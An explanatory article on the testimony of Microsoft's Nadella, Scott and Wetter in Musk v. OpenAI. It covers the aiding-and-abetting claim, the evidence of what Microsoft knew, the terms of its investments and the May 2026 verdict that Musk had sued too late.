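# Microsoft executives' testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

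## The claims against Microsoft, the witnesses and the verdict

*Musk v. OpenAI* is the common name of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in the federal court for the Northern District of California (case 4:24-cv-04722). Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and two of its founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business. He accused Microsoft, which invested about $13 billion in that business, of knowingly helping them. Three Microsoft executives testified: Satya Nadella, the chief executive; Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer; and Michael Wetter, who works on investments and acquisitions. In May 2026 a jury in Oakland found that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the claims on trial, including the one against Microsoft.

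### From charity to lawsuit

Musk, Altman, Brockman and the computer scientist Ilya Sutskever founded OpenAI, Inc. as a nonprofit in December 2015. Gonzalez Rogers recounted the history in a ruling of 15 January 2026, published as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Musk gave about $38 million. He paid $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017, and his gifts also included $12.7 million for office rent, which he went on paying until September 2020. (His lawyer has put the total nearer $45 million, according to Fortune (2025).)

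By 2017 the founders thought donations would never cover the cost of the AI they wanted to build, but they could not agree on what should replace donations or who would be in charge. Musk resigned from the board in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money in exchange for a capped return. The nonprofit then moved its staff and nearly all of its intellectual property to the subsidiary. Microsoft agreed to invest its first $1 billion that July.

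Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, and brought the federal case on 5 August 2024. He added Microsoft as a defendant on 14 November 2024, in an amended complaint that also added his AI company, xAI, as a plaintiff and named Reid Hoffman, a former OpenAI director who sits on Microsoft's board. Because Microsoft was added three months after the federal case began, it had a different deadline from everyone else.

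### What Musk had to prove

The claim against Microsoft that went to trial was aiding and abetting a breach of duty. It requires that OpenAI's leaders breached their duty, that Microsoft actually knew of the breach, and that Microsoft substantially assisted it.

Musk alleged breach of a charitable trust. Such a trust holds property given for a stated charitable purpose, and those who hold the property must use it for that purpose. The test in California is whether the donor meant to create a trust, whether there was property to put in it, and whether the purpose was charitable. Musk said he had given his money on two terms, that OpenAI stay a nonprofit and that it stay open source. OpenAI replied that he had made an ordinary gift for its general purposes, which creates no trust. The two can be hard to tell apart. Money left to a hospital outright is a gift, but money left to the same hospital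 to support medical research can be a trust, even if the hospital already does research. Gonzalez Rogers thought the evidence on Musk's terms conflicted enough to need a trial.

She took the test for knowledge from *Casey v. U.S. Bank*, a 2005 California appeals court decision. The helper must have had "actual knowledge of the specific primary wrong", and a "vague suspicion of wrongdoing" is not enough. A plaintiff can prove this without an admission, using circumstantial evidence that the defendant must have known. A Microsoft executive could know that OpenAI was a nonprofit, that Musk had funded it and that it was becoming a commercial business, yet lack the required knowledge because they did not know that the change broke a duty to anyone.

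Assistance was the easier part of the claim for Musk to prove. Microsoft had supplied money and computing power, and when it asked the judge to end the claim before trial, it disputed knowing of a breach but did not dispute assistance. It also argued that it had never intended to assist a breach, but she found no separate requirement of intent. Making the investments deliberately would be enough if Microsoft knew they were helping a breach.

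Lawyers call aiding and abetting secondary liability because the helper answers for the main wrongdoer's wrong. Microsoft objected that Musk's damages expert had not separated the gains due to its own conduct from those due to OpenAI's. Gonzalez Rogers sided with Musk in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She ruled that he did not have to separate the gains, and that a helper can be made to give up the profit it drew from the wrong it assisted. She left the jury to decide which of Microsoft's investments, if any, had contributed to the harm. The claim against Microsoft also depends on a claim against OpenAI's leaders, because without one there is no wrong for Microsoft to have aided.

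The aiding and abetting claim has different names in different documents, but it is a single claim. In January the judge called it aiding and abetting a breach of *fiduciary duty*, the duty of someone who holds property or power for another's benefit. On the verdict form and in most trial reports, it is aiding and abetting a breach of *charitable trust*. Both names refer to the same duty, because people who hold property in a charitable trust owe a fiduciary duty to use it as the trust requires, and in the January ruling the judge traced OpenAI's alleged fiduciary duty to Musk back to the charitable trust. By the time of trial, the trust claim was the only one left that alleged a breach of that duty, so the more specific name was also more accurate.

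### The ruling of January 2026

Musk originally brought more claims against Microsoft. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the allegation that Microsoft had aided a fraud, according to a summary of her decision by the legal research service Midpage (2025). Three claims remained in the first part of the case, and Microsoft asked for summary judgment on all of them, a ruling that ends a claim before trial when no material fact is in real dispute.

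Microsoft won on two claims. The claim of tortious interference with contract, which alleged that Microsoft had induced OpenAI to break an agreement with Musk, failed because Musk had already abandoned the contract claim on which it depended, as his lawyers conceded at the hearing. The unjust enrichment claim failed because Musk could point to no benefit that Microsoft had received directly from him. Losing that claim made little difference to Musk because it rested on the same evidence as aiding and abetting and sought the same relief. The judge noted that he could still pursue Microsoft's gains as a remedy if he won on aiding and abetting.

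The judge refused Microsoft's request on the aiding and abetting claim itself. She cited a 2018 email in which Scott wondered whether OpenAI's donors knew of its commercial plans, notes of an October 2020 Microsoft meeting at which Nadella raised Musk's views, and evidence that executives knew of OpenAI's mission and of a later plan to take formal control away from the nonprofit. In Microsoft's favor, she noted that there might be no deposition testimony that anyone had told the company of duties owed to Musk, and that OpenAI had promised in its contracts that the deals would breach no obligation to a third party. In her view, that evidence contradicted Musk's account but was not enough to defeat it.

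The judge described Musk's evidence as "considerable", but on a motion for summary judgment she had to view it in the light most favorable to him, as the side resisting the motion. Her ruling meant that a reasonable jury could conclude that Microsoft knew, and she made it without finding that Microsoft did.

### Two phases and an advisory jury

The court had divided the case into two phases in April 2025. The first covered the charity-related claims, and the second covered the antitrust claims, some other claims and OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk. Atkins (2025) reported in *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* that the judge put phase one on a fast track and stayed the antitrust claims indefinitely.

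Shortly before the trial, Musk dropped his fraud claims as well, according to Particle.news' *Musk v. OpenAI Heads to Trial After Judge Narrows Case*. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and a claim of aiding and abetting against Microsoft. Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* describes how Gonzalez Rogers then divided phase one itself into liability and remedies. The jury would hear only the liability part.

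The jury was also advisory, so its verdict guided the judge but did not bind her. Federal judges may use an advisory jury when the parties have no right to a jury trial, but they seldom do. The law professor Shari Diamond said in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the verdict has "no standing" with a higher court. An appeal court reviews the judge's own decision.

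### The Microsoft witnesses

Jury selection began on 27 April 2026. The jurors heard more than 20 witnesses over 11 days of testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging* (2026). Nadella testified in person on 11 May and Scott on 13 May. The judge had already drawn on Nadella's deposition in her January ruling. A deposition is sworn questioning before trial that lawyers may later play or read to the jury.

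According to some reports, the jury watched Wetter's video deposition on 11 May; according to others, he testified in person on 13 May. Both may be right. Under the federal rules, a party can play the recorded deposition of an opposing company's officer or chosen representative as part of its own case, and the company can still call the same person live when its turn comes. Musk's lawyers presented their evidence first, so I infer that Wetter probably appeared by recording on 11 May and in person two days later.

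Musk had no expert to interpret Microsoft's conduct for the jury. His nonprofit expert, the law professor David Schizer, had not covered it in his report, and the judge barred him from discussing it after Musk conceded the point. The case on Microsoft's knowledge therefore relied heavily on what its executives had written at the time and how they explained it under oath.

### A verdict about dates

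On 18 May the nine jurors returned a unanimous verdict after deliberating for less than two hours. They decided the case on the statute of limitations, the law that sets how long a person may wait before suing. That period can start after the wrong occurs, when the plaintiff discovers it or has reason to. Musk dated his discovery to the announcement of Microsoft's $10 billion investment in January 2023, which would have put his suit well within the limit.

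MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026) reported that the verdict form had eight questions, starting with those on time limits. The American Bazaar gave the cut-off date for each claim. A claim was too late if Musk knew or should have known of the alleged wrong before its cut-off date.

| Claim | Defendants | Cut-off date | Jury's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
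| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the nonprofit | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The same, and OpenAI's for-profit company | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Aiding and abetting | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 | None |

The dates follow from the filings. Counting back three years from the August 2024 suit gives the first, and counting back two years, the shorter limit for unjust enrichment, gives the second. Microsoft's date is three years before Musk added it to the case. (MLex gave August 2021 for every defendant except Microsoft, but the two-year limit that Gonzalez Rogers applied to unjust enrichment in January supports the later date for that claim.)

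News reports disagree about whether the jury decided the aiding-and-abetting claim against Microsoft, the last row of the table. GeekWire's *Jury finds Musk waited too long to sue OpenAI and Microsoft* reports that the jurors rejected it on the same grounds as the other claims. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) reports that they never reached it. The verdict form supports Law360's account. According to Chakraborty's question-by-question account in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the jurors answered "yes" to questions 1 and 3, finding that the trust and enrichment claims were out of time, and the instructions then told them to skip everything else, including aiding and abetting.

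The claim against Microsoft failed because the claim it depended on had failed, so the jury made no finding about what Microsoft knew or whether it had helped. Nor did the jury decide whether Musk had missed the deadline for suing Microsoft, as Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, had asked it to find. In his closing argument, Cohen told the jurors to remember one thing, a September 2020 tweet in which Musk wrote that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. The tweet predates all three cut-offs and may well have influenced the answers the jurors did give.

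Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted the verdict and dismissed the claims from the bench, including those against Microsoft, and promised a short written ruling. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence to support the jury's finding". Microsoft welcomed the outcome, saying that the "facts and the timeline in this case have long been clear" and that it remained committed to its work with OpenAI.

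### The money and the appeal

The verdict also ended the remedies proceedings, which had already begun. Press figures for what Musk wanted range from $134 billion to $180 billion. The best documented figure comes from his own court filing of January 2026, which sought $79 billion to $134 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). His expert, the economist C. Paul Wazzan, reached that range by crediting Musk's contributions with 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value. Microsoft's share was $13.3 billion to $25.06 billion, according to Particle.news' *Musk seeks up to $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft*, and Musk sought the rest from OpenAI. The defendants called the method unverifiable. Gonzalez Rogers held that Wazzan had explained his percentages adequately, and made clear that whether she agreed with him was irrelevant.

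After the verdict, DW reported that Musk had sought about $150 billion for the OpenAI nonprofit, and SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, reported that he had sought up to $180 billion. Musk also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts and undo OpenAI's 2025 restructuring.

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for the western states. When he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeal courts are reluctant to overturn findings of fact. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) noted that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult. A party also normally has to wait for a final judgment on the whole case before appealing, and the phase two claims were still open. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, expected to ask the court for permission to appeal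 without waiting for them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) describes an appeal that Musk had announced but not yet filed, despite its headline. As of December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether he has filed one or whether Gonzalez Rogers has entered a final judgment.

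## What Microsoft knew about OpenAI's promises to donors

The jury's verdict addressed only the statute of limitations, so nobody has decided whether Microsoft knew of a breach of duty at OpenAI. Microsoft said it had never heard of any conditions on Musk's gifts. Musk's lawyers tried to prove that it had, using Microsoft's own emails and meeting notes, beginning with an email Kevin Scott wrote in March 2018.

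### Scott's email

Relations between the two companies were poor at the time. In August 2017 Microsoft's cloud executives had balked at the cost of the computing power OpenAI wanted to train a system to play the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI took the project to Google. GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 documents from the case, describes an irritable debate inside Microsoft in early 2018 over whether OpenAI was worth keeping as a customer. Scott complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft "like a bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the processors used to train AI models.

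In March Altman brought Microsoft a new plan for a commercial venture that would sell AI training hardware and related services, according to the January 2026 ruling published by FindLaw. Nadella circulated the plan, and Scott replied on 7 March: "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had "funded an open effort" to gather machine learning talent so that OpenAI could "go build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

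Musk's lawyers read this as a warning that Microsoft ignored when it invested. They say the company's own technology chief saw the conflict with donors more than a year before the first investment. Scott's wording helps their case because his contrast between an "open effort" and a "closed, for profit thing" covers both of the terms Musk says he set, open source and nonprofit status.

Scott first explained the email publicly in his testimony. GeekWire reported that he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, and had not meant to raise bigger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI, OpenAI had recently left Microsoft's Azure cloud for Google's, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction". He said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft director,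 not Musk.

The explanation fits the tone of the earlier emails, but it may help Microsoft less than it first appears to. If Scott doubted that OpenAI was entitled to go commercial when donors had paid for something else, he was close to the question that a charitable trust claim raises. That doubt would be more useful to Musk than a vague unease about the mission. Scott also wrote "donors", in the plural.

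However, Scott was guessing. His phrases "I wonder" and "I can't imagine" suggest that he had not seen the terms of anyone's gift, and aiding and abetting requires more than suspicion. He was also writing about a hardware business. The company in which Microsoft invested 16 months later, with its cap on investors' returns, did not yet exist. The email is good evidence that Scott could see why donors might object to a closed, commercial OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that he knew such a business would breach a duty to them.

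### The dinner with Altman

Scott testified that later in 2018 he had dinner with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive, at the Flea Street Cafe in Menlo Park. There he learned that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit subsidiary and joining the nonprofit's board. He also learned that OpenAI was raising $500 million, that Altman was leaving the start-up investor Y Combinator to run OpenAI full time, and that the subsidiary would have a "capped profit" structure. Scott had never seen such a structure and called it "surprising and interesting".

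Microsoft's answer to the email was that Hoffman, the donor Scott had wondered about, turned out to be in favor. But Hoffman could give up only his own conditions. He could not release OpenAI from any promise it had made to Musk. His approval was also self-interested, since he stood to profit from the subsidiary. In March 2019 Altman told Musk that "Reid and Vinod" (Hoffman and, presumably, the investor Vinod Khosla) had led the subsidiary's first funding round.

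Microsoft knew of Musk's prominent role in OpenAI. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 listed him as a founder and co-chair. In June 2017, he spoke to Nadella to ask for the Dota computing power. During the debate of early 2018, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, suggested to colleagues that the Dota project partly reflected Musk's wish to alarm people about AI.

The dinner can help explain Scott's state of mind, which is what the legal test concerns. If he was worried about one donor and then heard that this donor was putting in more money, he might honestly have stopped worrying. This explanation depends on Hoffman being the donor Scott meant, and the support for that in the trial reports is Scott's own testimony, given eight years after he wrote the email.

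### Open source and nonprofit law

Scott testified that, when he wrote the email, he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. In a short cross-examination, Musk's lawyer showed him an earlier message in which Horvitz wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it.

This was awkward for Scott, who had himself called OpenAI "an open effort". The two can be reconciled, because a laboratory can publish its research without releasing its code. But OpenAI's openness was known at Microsoft. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Nadella asked colleagues how it could remain truly "open" if it was tied only to Amazon's cloud. The exchange did more to hurt Scott's credibility than to prove knowledge of a breach, since OpenAI could have held openness as a tenet without promising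 it to Musk as a condition of his donations.

The lawyer also asked whether Microsoft had specifically checked compliance with nonprofit law. Scott said he did not know and that others on Microsoft's team had handled the legal work.

If nobody at Microsoft checked what OpenAI had promised donors, that would suggest carelessness. It could also support a finding of *constructive knowledge*, meaning what a careful company would have found out. Musk had argued before trial that constructive knowledge was enough for his separate unjust enrichment claim against Microsoft, but the judge threw out that claim on other grounds. Aiding and abetting requires actual knowledge, so a failure to check would help him only if it suggested that Microsoft had avoided asking because it suspected the answer.

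Under similar questioning, Nadella acknowledged that he knew of nobody who had worked full time for the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants, research or open-source releases from it, GeekWire reported. He had earlier told the jury that the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world". For Musk, the admission suggested that the head of OpenAI's biggest investor had seen no working charity. But Nadella's being unaware of any activity does not mean he knew there was none, and he was describing what he knew in 2026, not when he approved the deals.

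### OpenAI's assurances and Microsoft's due diligence

Microsoft mainly replied that it had looked for obstacles and found none. Scott testified that after the dinner Microsoft still had "a substantial amount of diligence" to do on OpenAI's technology, finances, legal position and governance. Michael Wetter testified that the company's normal checks found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". Local News Matters reported that Microsoft called both men to show that it believed it was free to invest because it had found no agreement with Musk about a for-profit subsidiary.

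In the 2019 investment agreement and the accompanying collaboration contract, OpenAI's nonprofit and its subsidiary also assured Microsoft that they had the authority to sign and that the deals would not put them in breach of any obligation to a third party. They repeated this in 2021, and the 2023 version of the collaboration contract contained a similar promise about third parties. Microsoft also pointed to OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption, which disclosed no agreement with Musk.

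Lawyers call statements like these representations, and they are routine in large investments. They mainly settle who bears the loss if the statement proves false. They show what OpenAI told Microsoft, and an honest investor would normally rely on them, but they cannot show what Microsoft's executives believed, because a buyer who knows about a problem can still ask the seller to sign a promise that there is none. The assurances also came from the organization whose leaders Musk accused of the breach. If Altman and Brockman were deceiving a donor, they had a strong reason to assure an investor that there was no problem.

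If OpenAI's leaders hid Musk's terms from Microsoft, then Microsoft did not know them, which also helps its defense. By Musk's own account, his understanding with the founders came from private dealings that an investor's lawyers might never see. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, told the jurors that Musk was the only witness on either side to support his claim that there were conditions. Russell Cohen, a lawyer for Microsoft, argued in closing that the company had never known of any conditions "because they do not exist", as reported in Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

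Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, countered that the trust arose from the nonprofit's founding charter, the mission statement on its website, and Musk's purpose in giving. If so, a search for conditions bearing Musk's name would miss the relevant evidence. The purpose was public, and Microsoft had known it from the start, since Nadella sent OpenAI's introductory blog post to his executives the day after the founding. Gonzalez Rogers left room for this argument in January, when she wrote of alleged duties to "OpenAI's donors, including Musk".

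I think the knowledge dispute depends mainly on what Musk had to prove Microsoft knew. His evidence that it knew of private terms was thin. But if he only had to show that Microsoft knew the charity's purpose and knew that the commercial deals betrayed it, the first half was beyond dispute and he had only the second left to prove.

Daniel Hemel, a tax lawyer who testified for OpenAI, found that 92 percent of the 100 largest US charities had for-profit subsidiaries. He said it was not exceptional for a subsidiary to be larger than its parent, citing the trust that runs a school in Pennsylvania and owns the Hershey chocolate company. An investor could therefore see a charity with a large for-profit subsidiary and not suspect a problem. Hemel's findings are less reassuring for a charity that had transferred nearly all of its intellectual property and its whole staff to the subsidiary.

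### Musk's silence and his tweet

Microsoft also argued that if its deals had violated Musk's terms, he would have told it so. Its lawyer Jay Jurata asked Nadella whether Musk had got in touch to object to the 2019 partnership, the exclusive license to OpenAI's GPT-3 language model in 2020 or the $10 billion investment in 2023. Nadella said no each time, and added, "We have each other's phone numbers" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Jurata later told The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that this was one of the two things he would remember best about the trial.

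The argument has some force, because Musk had approached Nadella directly when he wanted computing power, but it also has gaps. A donor who thinks a charity has wronged him would naturally complain to the charity, and Musk did. Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest* reports that he called the $10 billion deal "a bait and switch" in a text exchange with Altman. Musk had also objected in 2020, though not by telephone. Jurata's list of milestones omitted the $2 billion investment of March 2021, which Microsoft did not disclose until January 2023.

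OpenAI announced the GPT-3 license on 22 September 2020, eight days after Musk's last payment. The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes the Twitter thread that followed. One user tagged Musk and wrote, "I thought OpenAI was supposed to democratize this tech". Another suggested renaming the company "ClosedAI". Musk joined in on 24 September, writing that the license did "seem like the opposite of open" and that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

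Microsoft's leaders appear to have noticed. Notes of an October 2020 meeting of its executives record Nadella saying that the company needed to "think … through" Musk's perspective on "closed openai", a phrase very close to the joke in the thread. According to the same notes, the executives were wary of getting "caught up in something" because "we are effectively owning". The quotation breaks off there, and Gonzalez Rogers presumed that the missing word was OpenAI.

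These notes are the best evidence that Musk's objection reached the top of Microsoft, and they predate the investments of 2021 and 2023. But they are fragmentary, and the "something" could have been a legal dispute over a charity's assets, bad publicity, or the attention of regulators. Musk's tweet did not mention his donations or a broken promise, so an executive who read it would have learned that a famous co-founder thought OpenAI had stopped being open, but not necessarily that he had a legal right to stop it.

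Microsoft relied far more on the tweet than Musk did. Cohen first got Musk to agree that he was "literal" and "said what he meant", then showed him the tweet. The tweet was dated more than a year before 14 November 2021, the cut-off for the claim against Microsoft. Musk answered that he had meant it when he wrote it, but that Altman had later assured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission and could still make its technology public. Cohen asked no further questions.

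The tweet could therefore both help and hurt each side. Microsoft told the jury that it showed Musk knew he had a claim, but maintained that its own executives, who were discussing his complaint a month later, did not know of any wrongdoing. Musk wanted the tweet to count as a warning to Microsoft, but not as evidence that he had understood the situation himself.

The law made Microsoft's position easier to defend. Musk's time to sue began to run once he should have known of the wrong, but Microsoft was liable only if it actually knew. The same two sentences could therefore be enough to start the time limit without being enough to make Microsoft liable.

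Musk's explanation for the delay also weakened his evidence of what Microsoft knew. Molo told the jury that the 2019 and 2021 deals were acceptable because they capped Microsoft's return at reasonable amounts, and that only the 2023 deal, which was larger and gave Microsoft wider rights to OpenAI's technology, amounted to "stealing the charity". But Scott's email and the October 2020 notes were written years before that deal. If nothing was wrong until 2023, neither document can show that Microsoft knew of a breach already under way. At most, they show that Microsoft knew what some donors expected and so might have recognized the breach when it came.

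### Why the judge sent the question to trial

When Gonzalez Rogers ruled in January 2026, she also had a document from closer to the 2023 deal. In February 2022 Altman told Microsoft of a plan to restructure OpenAI because its "unusual structure", in which a nonprofit controlled a company, was causing difficulties as it became more commercial. One aim was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Under US tax law, a charity can lose its tax exemption if it serves private interests more than incidentally. Microsoft therefore knew, before it committed the $10 billion, that OpenAI saw a legal risk in combining a charity with a business and was considering weakening the charity's control to reduce that risk. However, the risk OpenAI described concerned tax law rather than a broken promise to donors.

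The judge thought a jury could infer from the evidence as a whole that Microsoft knew about OpenAI's promises to donors, though she did not treat the plan, Scott's email or the October 2020 notes as proof on their own. Microsoft's evidence "only contradicts" Musk's version, she wrote, and factual disputes are resolved at trial.

She ruled four months before Scott explained the email to the jury, and she had to read the documents as favorably to Musk as they reasonably allowed. At trial, Musk lost that advantage and had to persuade the jurors that Microsoft more likely than not knew of a breach.

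## What Microsoft paid, what it received and what it could block

Besides knowledge, Musk had to prove that Microsoft gave "substantial assistance or encouragement" to the alleged breach, a point the company had not disputed before trial. Microsoft first supplied OpenAI with computing in 2016, and at one stage it had provided 98 percent of the capital in the for-profit subsidiary. It is harder to determine how much of that help served the alleged breach and how much simply paid for OpenAI's research, because that depends on the terms of each deal.

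### From sponsor to investor

Microsoft's earliest help went to the charity, and Musk approved it. In 2016 OpenAI ran its research on Amazon's cloud, under a contract that gave it $50 million of computing for $10 million. That August, according to the emails GeekWire reviewed, Altman told Musk that he had negotiated a $50 million "compute donation" from Microsoft over three years, and asked whether he minded OpenAI leaving Amazon. Musk replied that he slightly preferred Microsoft. The January ruling instead describes the arrangement as discounted computing in exchange for naming Microsoft as a sponsor.

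Microsoft had commercial reasons even then. An internal slide deck from the same month listed the chance to win a prominent customer from Amazon, a "halo effect" for Azure's new GPU service, and access to developers and start-ups. A company can help a charity for its own benefit without doing anything wrong, so a profit motive alone in the later deals is weak evidence against Microsoft.

For the next two years, Microsoft's executives doubted that OpenAI was worth the money. When OpenAI asked for computing power for its Dota project in 2017, the cloud executive Jason Zander told Nadella that he valued the publicity but would not "take a complete bath" to get it. By January 2018, another executive was struggling to find anyone at Microsoft to sponsor a larger deal. Harry Shum, who led the company's AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI" (artificial general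 intelligence, or AI that matches or surpasses human abilities). Scott's main worry about refusing was that OpenAI might "storm off to Amazon in a huff" and disparage Microsoft as it left.

Google's progress changed their minds. In June 2019 Scott told Nadella and Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train AI models with Google's. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

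Scott and Hood then asked Microsoft's board to approve a $1 billion investment, in a confidential memo that GeekWire described when Scott testified. Scott wrote that Google had pulled ahead with its own training infrastructure and that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" the results. He argued that without OpenAI, Microsoft would have to build its own program with too little experience and talent. He also wanted a "frontier AI workload" on Azure because serving such a demanding customer would teach Microsoft what to build.

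Gates was unconvinced and, according to Nadella's deposition, wanted Microsoft to "just do our own". Nadella said he and Scott drove the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was more promising than the alternatives. On this evidence, Microsoft had an ordinary business reason to invest that was unconnected with any donor, though that reason would not excuse the company if it knew of a breach.

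### The three investments

Microsoft made its main investments in three rounds. FindLaw's text of the January ruling gives the terms.

| Date | Invested | Return cap | Cap as a multiple | Cloud and license terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 | Microsoft becomes exclusive cloud supplier to the nonprofit and its subsidiary, and gets a one-year exclusive license to commercialize one model |
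| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 | Microsoft builds more supercomputing capacity and gets wider commercial rights |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 | 6 | Microsoft builds still more capacity and gets wider rights to intellectual property |

Microsoft invested another $750 million in late 2024. In its annual report for the year to June 2026, it still put its total commitments at $13.0 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion. The $13 billion that Microsoft is usually said to have invested is therefore the amount it committed.

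The 2019 license bears most directly on Musk's complaint, because OpenAI could not release the licensed model as open source while the license lasted. If OpenAI had promised Musk openness, as he said, Microsoft had signed a contract that prohibited it, at least for one model and one year. Microsoft's money and computing power are less direct evidence, because OpenAI could have used them for open research too.

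*Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reported that the 2023 deal extended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology to include AGI. Microsoft could also place 20 of its engineers at OpenAI during the first three years. Nadella accepted that this would make one in ten engineers there a Microsoft employee.

The multiples do not support Molo's argument that reasonable caps set the first two deals apart from the third. Relative to the amount invested, the 2019 cap was the highest of the three, and the 2023 cap began at the same multiple as the second deal's. The 2023 deal's size, broader rights and yearly cap increase were better grounds for singling it out. But if only that deal helped a breach, the first $3 billion and the caps attached to it are not part of the case against Microsoft.

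### The $92 billion memo

In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo that listed a $92 billion return on the company's $13 billion investment. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) called this a goal, and the deal's term for it was "target redemption amount". The figure is the sum of the three caps ($20 billion, $12 billion and $60 billion), about seven times the investment. It was the most Microsoft could receive before any increase in the caps, and Smith could calculate it without predicting OpenAI's profits.

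A footnote in the memo mentioned the 20 percent annual increase. Molo applied it to the whole $92 billion and said that the total would more than double in less than four years. Four increases multiply a sum by 1.2⁴, or about 2.07, which gives two possible results:

- If only the 2023 cap rises, $60 billion becomes $124.4 billion. Adding the earlier caps of $32 billion gives $156.4 billion, an increase of 70 percent.
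- If all the caps rise, $92 billion becomes $190.8 billion.

The lower figure has better support. Gonzalez Rogers, citing the 2023 investment documents, applied the increase only to the $60 billion cap. Press accounts of the footnote apply it to the full $92 billion but do not quote the footnote's wording. Luciano-Adams also mentions an adjustment for inflation, which neither calculation includes. Only the January 2025 increase took effect before the caps ended that October. It would have raised the limit to $104 billion, or to $110.4 billion on Molo's reading.

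Hood was skeptical of the cap as early as July 2019, when she wrote to Nadella and Scott that it was larger than 90 percent of public companies and that she was "not sure it is terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Azure revenue to bring Microsoft far more than the investment itself if OpenAI succeeded. Her email helps Musk because the cap was the part of the new structure meant to preserve the charity's share. But most start-up investors have no cap on their returns, and a cap of 20 times the investment still leaves something for the charity if the company becomes valuable enough.

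David Schizer, Musk's nonprofit expert, tried to show how little the charity was guaranteed. He testified that under the 2023 terms, OpenAI had to generate $275 billion to pay all its investors in full. The nonprofit's share of that was $6.08 billion, about 2.2 percent, while Microsoft's was 15 times larger. He asked whether Microsoft's contribution was worth that much more.

His comparison leaves out what each side put in. The agreement valued the nonprofit's intellectual property at $60.8 million, so the nonprofit's guaranteed return was 100 times its contribution, against seven times for Microsoft. The nonprofit was also due whatever remained after the investors had been paid. The $60.8 million valuation looks easier to challenge, since it was a low price for technology on which OpenAI had built its business.

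### Nadella on risk and the nonprofit

When Molo remarked that $92 billion was "not bad", Nadella replied that he should also write down "zero" or "negative". Nadella defended the deals by saying that Microsoft had taken a risk nobody else would take and could have lost everything. He called the decision to invest a "one-way door". He said Microsoft could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams.

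Molo confronted Nadella with an email he wrote in April 2022, when Microsoft was preparing the $10 billion investment. In it, Nadella said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. IBM had chosen Microsoft's operating system for its personal computer in the early 1980s, and Microsoft later overtook it. According to GeekWire, Nadella told the jury that Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI" and needed access to the technology it was paying for. The email supports his account of the risk and helps explain why Microsoft bargained for so much of OpenAI's intellectual property.

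Microsoft appears to have encouraged OpenAI to commercialize, as well as funding it to do so. Mira Murati, then an OpenAI vice president, wrote in her notes that a $100 million revenue target was the company's most cited goal in 2022. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Scott wanted OpenAI to reach the target before Microsoft made its next investment. In January 2023 Nadella texted Altman about introducing a paid version of ChatGPT, saying "sooner is best".

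Murati's notes are secondhand on the crucial point, since they record Altman's account of what the Microsoft executives had said. Altman was also willing to pursue revenue, telling Microsoft's team during the 2021 negotiations that he wanted to "make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". An investor that asks a willing company for revenue may be encouraging a breach, but only if earning the revenue betrays the charity.

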